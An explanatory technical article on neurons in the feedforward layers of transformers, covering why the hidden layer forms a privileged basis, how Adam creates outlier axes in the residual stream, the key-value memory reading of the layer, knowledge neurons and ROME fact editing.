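# Neurons in the wide feedforward layer of transformers as a basis for features

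## The feedforward layer, its width, and what makes a basis privileged

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a stack of blocks with the same design but different weights. At every token position, it carries a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream, from the first block to the last. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward layer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both layers take the stream as input and add their output back to it.

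The feedforward layer contains a hidden layer that is wider than the residual stream, traditionally four times as wide. Each coordinate of this hidden layer is a neuron. Researchers who want to understand what a trained model computes try to break its activity into features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature, because the neurons are already identified. The transformer's structure gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but there are also reasons for them not to, and the width of the layer affects both.

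### The formula, plain and gated

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Their feedforward layer is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. The matrix $W_1$ widens it from $d$ numbers to $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ numbers, the max operation (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, and $W_2$ narrows the result back to $d$. Each block has its own weights, which it uses at every position. ReLU acts on each of the $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ numbers separately, and most of the argument about neurons depends on this.

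The same formula is a sum over neurons. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_1$, $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_2$ and $b_i$ for the $i$-th entry of $b_1$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x\cdot k_i + b_i)\; v_i \;+\; b_2 .$$

Neuron $i$ measures how far $x$ points along $k_i$, applies the nonlinearity, and adds $v_i$ to the stream in proportion to the result. That result, taken before $W_2$ is applied, is the neuron's value, or activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes the layer this way and calls $k_i$ the key vector and $v_i$ the value vector, terms that come from reading the layer as a memory.

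Most current models use a gated version. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several, and the one that caught on is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Each neuron now has two input vectors, a column of $W$ (the gate) and a column of $V$, and its value is the product of the factors they produce. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but each neuron is harder to interpret because describing what it responds to takes two vectors. The $V$ factor can also have either sign, so the same neuron can push the stream strongly along $v_i$ on one input and strongly in the opposite direction on another, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

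### Where the factor of four comes from

The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had a stream of 512 numbers and a hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, and their larger model had 1,024 and 4,096. They gave no reason for the factor of 4. When they kept the stream at 512 numbers and widened the hidden layer from 1,024 to 2,048 to 4,096 neurons, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) fell from 5.12 to 4.92 to 4.75. But the parameter count also grew, from 53 to 65 to 90 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding those parameters elsewhere in the model would have helped more. The factor of 4 was probably a reasonable early choice that later designers copied.

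Its width makes the feedforward layer the largest part of the model. With $d_{\mathrm{ff}} = 4d$, each of its two matrices has $4d^2$ entries, for a total of $8d^2$. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives the same count. Attention needs four $d \times d$ matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), or $4d^2$ entries. The feedforward layer therefore has two-thirds of the weights in a block, consistent with the "about two-thirds" in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). For $d = 1024$, the feedforward layer has roughly 8.4 million weights and attention has 4.2 million.

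Gating adds a third matrix. To keep the comparison fair, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* cut the hidden width by a third, from $4d$ to $\tfrac{8}{3}d$, so that the three matrices still total $8d^2$ weights. Many later models use wider layers than this. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) puts the hidden width of SwiGLU models at 3.5 to 4 times that of the stream, which gives $10.5d^2$ to $12d^2$ weights, or 72 to 75 percent of a block with standard attention. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (Liao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader range of 2 to 4 for current dense models, which run all their weights on every token. According to the configurations listed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million in all.

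Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count. They replace the single feedforward layer with many small ones, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The expansion factor then depends on whether one counts the neurons that run on a given token or all the neurons the layer owns. *SLEM* (2026) lists the dimensions of three open models, and the ratios follow by arithmetic (routed experts only, leaving out the two shared experts that ERNIE-4.5 runs on every token):

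| Model | Stream width | Neurons running per token | Ratio | Neurons in all experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 2,048 | 7,168 | 3.5 | 57,344 | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 4 | 65,536 | 32 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 2,560 | 9,216 | 3.6 | 98,304 | 38.4 |

The ratio of feedforward neurons to model width has hardly changed since 2017 if we count only the neurons used for each token. It has grown about tenfold if we count every neuron in the layer, so there are correspondingly more neurons that could each be dedicated to a single feature.

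A wide hidden layer may not be necessary for good performance. Liao and colleagues trained models in which each feedforward layer is a stack of small sub-layers, each narrower than the stream. The models also had a wider stream and fewer blocks. Earlier scaling experiments had found this "hourglass" shape worse, but these models matched conventional ones from 113 million to 8 billion parameters. At the three largest sizes, they needed 8.7 percent less training compute to reach the same average accuracy on downstream tests. If designers adopted this shape, each sub-layer would have fewer neurons than the stream has coordinates, and much of the reasoning below about spare room in the hidden layer would need redoing.

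### What the expansion does

The extra width of the hidden layer is useful only because of the nonlinearity. If the stream has $d = 1024$ and the hidden layer has 4,096 neurons, the 4,096 values before the nonlinearity are $xW_1 + b_1$. Since $x$ has only 1,024 numbers to vary, these values always lie in an affine subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. Without the nonlinearity, $W_1$ and $W_2$ could be multiplied into a single $1024 \times 1024$ matrix.

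The nonlinearity bends the slice out of its plane. In the smallest case, the stream is one number $x$ and there are two neurons, with keys $1$ and $-1$. Before ReLU, the pair is $(x, -x)$, which traces a straight line as $x$ varies. After ReLU, $x = 3$ gives $(3, 0)$ and $x = -3$ gives $(0, 3)$, so the line has folded onto the two axes and its points span both dimensions. The two neurons add up to $|x|$, which is not a linear function of $x$. The layer adds no information about $x$, but it gives the next matrix nonlinear functions of $x$ to combine.

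*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) examines how much of the added width trained models use. It reports a sweep over hidden widths from 1 to 8 times that of the residual stream, in models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and estimates the number of dimensions in use in two ways. The soft rank, which gives weak directions a fair amount of weight, grew almost in proportion to the width (exponents of 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 for the three sizes). The hard rank, which the strongest directions dominate, grew with exponents of only 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41, so doubling the width raised it by roughly a third to a half. The hard-rank fits are poor for two of the three sizes and the models are small, but most of the added width seems to go into many weak directions.

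Crowding is the other consequence of the shape, and it takes place in the stream. Every neuron has a key vector and a value vector, and all 4,096 of each must fit into 1,024 dimensions, where at most 1,024 vectors can be orthogonal (at right angles, with a dot product of zero). A short calculation shows how much overlap this forces. Suppose all the keys have length 1, and put their dot products into a $4096 \times 4096$ table. The table has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to 4,096. None of them is negative and at most 1,024 are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries, is smallest when those 1,024 eigenvalues are equal, at 4 each:

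$$\sum_{i,j} (k_i \cdot k_j)^2 \;\ge\; 1024 \times 4^2 \;=\; 4 \times 4096 .$$

That is 4 per neuron, of which 1 is the neuron's overlap with itself, so a neuron's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least 3 on average. Any single pair can still be nearly orthogonal, because a typical overlap of 0.027 is enough to reach that total. The same bound applies to the value vectors.

The hidden layer's 4,096 axes are exactly perpendicular, so a model could in principle give each of 4,096 features its own neuron without interference. It would still have to read those features from the residual stream and write them to it, and there they interfere slightly with one another.

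### Why the neurons are a privileged basis

A basis is a choice of coordinate axes, and the same vectors can be described in infinitely many bases. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something about the network makes its default axes special. Whether this is so depends on the network's symmetries, which are the changes of axes that can be compensated for elsewhere so that the network still computes the same function.

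Apart from normalisation, the model writes to and reads from the residual stream only through matrix multiplications and additions, so we can change the stream's coordinates without changing the output. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and every matrix that reads from it by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. Normalisation layers restrict $M$ to rotations, because they rescale the vector to a standard length before each read and a general $M$ changes lengths. (Some of them also treat coordinates individually, a complication discussed below.) Rotations alone still give infinitely many equivalent versions of the model, and nothing in the architecture picks one out, so the architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 of the stream to be more meaningful than any other direction.

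The hidden layer has a nonlinearity in the way. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which invertible matrices $A$ one can apply before a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and then make up for with some matrix $B$ after it:

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z .$$

If $\sigma$ is the identity, every invertible $A$ qualifies, as in the stream. For ReLU, only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings qualify. Rescaling works because ReLU of $2z$ is twice ReLU of $z$, so doubling a neuron's key and bias and halving its value vector leaves the output unchanged. For the sigmoid function, only reorderings qualify. *Relative Representations* (2024) extends the pattern to GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, where every allowed matrix is a reordering times a rescaling. For a gated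 neuron, one can also multiply its column of $V$ by any nonzero number, including a negative one, and divide its value vector by the same number. The sign of a gated neuron's value is therefore meaningful only together with its value vector.

A two-dimensional example shows that applying ReLU in rotated axes can change the result. In the original axes, ReLU sends $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

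One might hope that some cleverer matrix $B$, other than the reverse rotation, could repair the damage. None can. Three inputs show it:

- The input $(1, -1)$ arrives at $B$ as $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and has to leave as $(1, 0)$.
- The input $(1, 1)$ arrives as $(0, \sqrt{2})$ and has to leave as $(1, 1)$.
- These two requirements fix $B$ completely. The input $(1, 0)$ arrives as $(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$, and $B$ turns that into $(1, \tfrac12)$, when the right answer is $(1, 0)$.

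Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse for ReLU: any finite set of rays that all the allowed transformations preserve must lie along the coordinate axes. This means one could recover the neurons from the allowed transformations alone. They offered this as a *potential* justification for studying individual neurons, then looked for evidence in image-recognition networks.

In one experiment they transformed the inputs to a ReLU layer in a trained network, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. In another they counted the units that matched a recognisable visual concept along the original axes and along rotated ones. Rotation lowered the count in a standard ResNet-50 (a common image network), but not in a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt, neither of which had an activation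 function at the point of measurement. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity pulls features towards the axes, at least in image networks, but not that the features align with them completely. When the same researchers joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start, reordering and rescaling the neurons kept the accuracy loss under about 10 percent at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly better. If every neuron held one feature and both networks learned the same features, reordering and rescaling should have been enough.

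### Special axes in the residual stream, and Adam

Tim Dettmers, who works on compressing language models, found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, although the symmetry argument implies that no coordinate should stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had such outliers.

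The measure was kurtosis, which rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a residual stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors lowered it to almost exactly 3.

One experiment tested the symmetry argument by rotating the whole trained model, weights included, after replacing its normalisation with a version that treats all coordinates alike. The loss barely changed, so the trained network doesn't depend on the axes of its residual stream, as the argument predicts. The outliers remained under the altered normalisation. A second experiment trained new models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned just as well. When all layers shared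 one rotation, the outliers appeared in the axes the layers computed in and vanished from the stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Something in training therefore favours the axes in which the weights happen to be expressed, though the model doesn't need this preference.

By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's update by the square root of this average. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent steps directly opposite to it, but Adam divides each entry by its own size and so steps opposite to $(1, 1)$. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes $(\sqrt{10}, 0)$, Adam steps opposite to $(1, 0)$, which is the same direction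 as plain gradient descent. With Adam, the path of training therefore depends on the choice of axes even when the loss does not.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out exactly which changes of coordinates leave an optimiser's behaviour unchanged. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon behave identically under any rotation, whereas Adam does so only under reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. This is close to the list for ReLU, and the transformations on both lists leave the set of axes unchanged. Singh tested the claim inside attention heads, which have their own rotation symmetry, and not on the residual stream. Two copies of a transformer, rotated differently within each head, started as the same function but diverged on Adam's first step.

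Caples and Neuhaus (2024) directly tested what causes the residual stream's privileged basis in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 in the other run, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam causes the privileged basis, which seems right for that model.

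That explanation is too simple for larger models. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between the normalisation layers and the optimiser. They found that removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, eliminated most of the outliers even with Adam. At 7 billion parameters, their version of kurtosis peaked below 10, against more than 600 in the standard design. Keeping the normalisation but changing the optimiser to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it adapts during training, reduced the same measure from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model.

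Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, separated the causes in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam. It was still 1,575 when Adam trained only the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) and Muon trained everything else. Without Adam it was 361, much lower but still far from zero. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave normalisation a single scale for all coordinates and added matrices that mix the embedding coordinates. In that last setup, Adam was again training the embeddings. So Adam is a major cause, but other operations that treat coordinates one at a time also contribute.

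None of this makes a stream coordinate a good candidate for a feature. Kurtosis detects that some axes carry unusually large values, but not whether those values mean anything. The stream's special axes also come from training practices that a different recipe can remove with little or no loss in performance, whereas a hidden neuron's axis is part of the function the network computes and remains under any optimiser.

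### Features on and off the axes

The field has no agreed definition of a feature stricter than "a property of the input that the model represents", but the terms for how neurons relate to features are better defined. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They concede that it might be responding to a single property that people don't recognise, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has combined unrelated features in one neuron.

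Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This can be useful when few features are present at once. However, a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a two-neuron layer might represent two features along the diagonals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic, but the features are at right angles, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. If the same layer represented three features, no rotation could do this, and describing the features would require more directions than the layer has dimensions.

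Elhage and colleagues expect two opposing pressures on a hidden layer. The nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, but the benefit of representing more features than there are neurons works against this alignment and may outweigh it. A privileged basis therefore makes alignment plausible but doesn't guarantee it. It helps to separate three questions that discussions of neurons often conflate.

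- Are the axes special? For the hidden layer this is a matter of algebra, and the answer is yes for every nonlinearity in common use. For the residual stream it depends on how the model was trained.
- Do features lie on the axes? Algebra can't answer this. One has to look at trained models, and the answer can differ between layers, between models and between features in the same layer.
- Can training put features on the axes, and at what price? This is an engineering question, and a poor result for ordinary models doesn't settle it. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, for instance, trained a model in which each expert writes to its own coordinate of the layer's output, and those coordinates scored 0.523 on a test of how specific their descriptions are, against 0.375 in an ordinary dense model. That result concerns the coordinates a layer writes to, and the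 hidden neurons may behave differently.

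## Keys and values in a 16-layer Wikipedia model

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied individual neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled neurons, asked people what the inputs that most strongly activate each neuron have in common, and compared those inputs with what the neuron adds to the model's prediction. Their interpretation of the feedforward layer as a memory has influenced much later work on its neurons, including the claim that a few neurons can store a fact.

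### The layer as a memory

A neural memory, in the sense used here, is a list of paired vectors, each pair consisting of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Given an input $x$, the memory compares $x$ with every key, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and returns the average of the values weighted by those probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_i p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x\cdot k_j)} .$$

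The feedforward layer, written as a sum over neurons, has the same form, with ReLU in place of softmax. Ignoring biases, the weight on $v_i$ is $\max(0,\; x\cdot k_i)$ instead of $p_i$. Suppose three keys score 2, 1 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0. If the third score rises to 2, the softmax weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the ReLU weights become 2, 1 and 2. The weights in a softmax memory sum to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights. For a given input, each feedforward neuron's weight depends only on its own key, so any number of neurons can be active at once.

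Geva and colleagues credit the comparison to Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who in 2019 moved the feedforward weights into the attention layer as a fixed set of extra keys and values. That design worked, but it didn't show what the keys and values of an ordinary transformer contain. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the idea further back, to an appendix in one version of the original transformer paper.

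The algebra doesn't show that a neuron's key and value mean anything, since it holds equally for a layer with random weights. Irie and colleagues also revisit a 1960s result that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is a key-value memory of its training history. Its weight matrix is the starting matrix plus one term per training example, with the example's input as the key and its error signal as the value. The entries in that memory are training examples, not neurons. A layer can therefore be described as a memory even if its individual neurons mean nothing, so the experiments have to test whether they do.

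### What the keys respond to

The Wikipedia model has a stream of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 ReLU neurons in each layer, or 65,536 neurons in all. Geva and colleagues drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and labelled each pattern shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a repeated topic.

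The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes". Semantic patterns are more common from layer 10 up. A neuron in layer 13 responds when the text is partway through a range of times, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows.

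A second experiment, without annotators, also supports the division by depth. For each of 1,600 neurons, Geva and colleagues took the 50 prefixes that activated it most and deleted the first, the last or a random token. Deleting the last token changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This is consistent with lower neurons mostly matching the latest word and upper ones responding more to the topic.

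These results show that a neuron's strongest inputs resemble one another, but not that neurons are special in this respect. Similar texts tend to have similar vectors, so if one ranked a hundred million prefixes by how far they point along an arbitrary direction in the residual stream, the top 25 would probably resemble one another too. Geva and colleagues correctly argued that three matching prefixes would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but a comparison with random directions would have been more informative.

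### What 3.6 patterns per key implies

An count of 3.6 patterns per key does not necessarily mean that the typical neuron has three or four meanings, because the patterns can overlap. Geva and colleagues published all 25 prefixes for only one neuron, number 895 in layer 5. Its annotator recorded two patterns: "ends with the word 'press'" (21 prefixes) and "related to the press or news" (4 prefixes, 3 of which also end in "press"). Counting these as two meanings would exaggerate.

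However, the 21 prefixes include players who press a button, press conferences and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The neuron seems to detect the word "press" regardless of its meaning. Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of those end in "switched". A neuron that detects "press" and occasionally "switched" is arguably polysemantic, but the count of patterns excludes "switched" because it occurs only twice.

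The count also covers very little of what a neuron does. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10 to 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron is active on at least 10 percent of inputs. The training set has over 100 million tokens, so an average neuron is active on about ten million prefixes or more, and the annotators saw 25 of them. Later surveys measured how misleading top activations can be. The 3.6 figure is therefore moderate evidence against one meaning per neuron, but it isn't an estimate of how many meanings a neuron has.

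### What the values predict

To read a value vector, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output embedding matrix $E$, which the model uses at the end to turn the residual stream into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,v_i) .$$

This gives a ranking of words for each neuron. The ranking doesn't depend on how strongly the neuron fires, because a ReLU neuron's activation is positive whenever it fires, and multiplying all scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged.

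If a neuron works as a lookup from a pattern to a next word, the top word of its value vector should match the word that follows the training prefix that activates it most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never match. From layer 11 the match rate climbs, reaching 3.5 percent. That is almost 9,000 times the 0.0004 percent expected from drawing words at random from the vocabulary of roughly 270,000. Random drawing is a weak baseline, though, because "the" alone makes up about one word in twenty of English text, so guessing "the" for every neuron might do about as well as 3.5 percent.

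The value vectors that put the highest probability on a single word give better evidence, because their top words are often specific. Geva and colleagues took the top 100 of these vectors, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top word followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes, and for the other 54 it followed none. Some of the matching neurons behave like entries in a lookup table. One value vector in layer 15 ranks "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92 percent of the prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another, in layer 16, ranks "line" first, and "line" was the next word in 84 percent, as in "ship of the line".

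The failure in the lower layers has at least two possible explanations. The neurons there may write information for later layers to use rather than predict words. Or the lower layers may represent words along different directions from the final layer, in which case $E$ would not decode them correctly.

### How the memories combine

A neuron could have a clear meaning and still have little effect on the output. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text through the model and compared the top word of each layer's total output with the top word of each of that layer's 4,096 value vectors. At every layer, the output's top word matched none of the value vectors' top words in at least about 68 percent of cases.

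This is possible because the highest-scoring word in a sum of value vectors need not score highest in any one of them. Suppose one value vector gives three words the scores $(3, 2, 0)$ and another gives them $(0, 2, 3)$. The first vector ranks word one highest and the second ranks word three highest, but their sum is $(3, 4, 3)$, so word two scores highest overall. With hundreds of neurons active at once, this usually happens.

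The exceptions, where at least one value vector matched its layer's prediction, were mostly easy predictions. The predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of these cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43 percent. Single neurons may store a few very common continuations, but most other predictions need many neurons together.

The same thing happens between layers. For about a third of inputs, the model's final answer is already the top-ranked word in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. A feedforward layer usually leaves the stream's top word unchanged. When the top word changes, the new one is rarely the layer's own top word, and more often a word that neither the stream nor the layer ranked first. Geva and colleagues suggested that the layer might work by veto, lowering the score of the current top word so that another replaces it.

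### Value vectors that promote concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested the veto idea and found it mostly wrong. Because $E$ acts linearly, each neuron's contribution to each word's score has an exact formula. Neuron $i$, with activation $m_i$, adds $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to the score of word $w$, where $e_w$ is the row of $E$ for $w$. This multiplies the word's probability, before renormalisation, by $\exp(m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i))$.

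The measurements cover the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output. In GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, the strongest upward push on a word that rose to first place and stayed there averaged 8.5, and the strongest downward push averaged −4.9. For a word that lost first place, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean push was close to zero. So a word usually loses its lead because the layer raises other words. The last few layers are an exception, where some neurons push the word down strongly.

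The same paper asked whether value vectors encode something more general than a next word. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and noted any pattern shared by at least four. One GPT-2 vector promotes "drinks, coffee, tea, soda", and another promotes relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". This time there was a control, using random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones:

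| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a concept, value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Concepts per value vector | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Value vectors are clearly more interpretable than random ones, which is the kind of evidence the study of keys lacked. Even so, most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. The annotators may have missed some concepts, since they judged word fragments without context and spent 8.5 minutes on each vector. The tasks for keys and values were too different for the counts, 3.6 patterns per key and 1.1 to 1.5 concepts per value vector, to show that neurons write more cleanly than they read. Ye and colleagues later scored keys and values on a common benchmark.

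An intervention shows that these readings have some predictive power. Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held those neurons' activations at a high value while the model generated text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, but perplexity worsened from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead picked the ten vectors with an automatic toxicity rater, the share fell only to 52.7 percent, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of neurons.

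### Knowledge neurons

If values hold concepts, they might also hold facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that carry particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored every neuron by its effect on the right answer. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $a$, and let $\bar a$ be its normal activation. The score is

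$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(t\bar a)\, dt = P(\bar a) - P(0) .$$

The second equality is ordinary calculus, and it means that a neuron's score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if one switched off that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score, and then only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

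The method left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly because its threshold was adjusted until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The method nearly guarantees the drop, because it selects neurons for having that effect.

The other evidence is more informative. On sentences collected from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact (Ireland and Dublin, say) and 0.019 when it contained only the first. Facts about different relations shared almost no neurons. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by high activation alone, zeroing them lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.5 percent, so activation is a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

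These results don't show that each neuron stores a single fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared on average 1.23 of their roughly four neurons. The dataset has 27,738 facts with an average of 4.13 neurons each, or about 115,000 assignments, but BERT has only 36,864 neurons. Even if the assignments were spread evenly, each neuron would be assigned about three facts, and most of the identified neurons are actually in the top layers.

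### Editing facts

If a memory's entries can be read, it should also be possible to edit them. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method for this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first located a fact by causal tracing, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes in three runs. The first run feeds the model a prompt and records the probability of the right answer. The second adds noise to the subject (such as "Canada"), which lowers that probability. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored state probably carries the fact.

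ROME then changes the second matrix of a feedforward layer. As *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) explains, the key stands for a subject and the value for information about it. Let $h_*$ be the hidden layer's activations for the subject, and let $v_*$ be the output that would make the model give the new answer. The simplest change that works is

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{h_*^{\top}\,(v_* - h_* W_2)}{h_*\cdot h_*} .$$

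Multiplying out gives $h_* W_2' = v_*$, as desired, and any hidden vector at right angles to $h_*$ still produces the same output. ROME uses a refinement that changes the outputs for other common inputs less.

The key here is $h_*$, a pattern over all the neurons in the layer. In Geva and colleagues' account, each neuron has its own key, whereas ROME stores its new fact along a direction in the hidden layer that generally doesn't correspond to a single neuron. Successful editing would therefore support the view that the layer works as a memory, but would provide little evidence about whether individual neurons are the entries.

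The edits generalised best at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in the region identified by causal tracing. The other methods either failed to generalise beyond the edited sentence or also changed the answers for unrelated subjects. For instance, ordinary fine-tuning on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J always inserted the new fact but gave wrong answers to nearly 90 percent of prompts about neighbouring subjects. A successor called MEMIT could edit up to 10,000 facts.

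### The dispute over knowledge

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that feedforward neurons store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words appear together, rather than knowledge. They ran the search for knowledge neurons on grammar instead of facts and got equally clear results. In BERT, the search found one neuron for "these" and "those" with every noun they tried, and another for "this" and "that" with most nouns.

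Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which has no grammatical number (as in "scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks word statistics. They also point out that switching the neurons off had little effect, reversing the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2 percent of test sentences. They cite an evaluation of factual edits in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases.

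ROME did far better on that measure, at 96 to 100 percent, but its edits didn't carry over to related prompts as a change of belief would. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made it say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that the results of causal tracing don't match the effects of ROME edits well, which weakens the argument that successful edits show where facts are stored.

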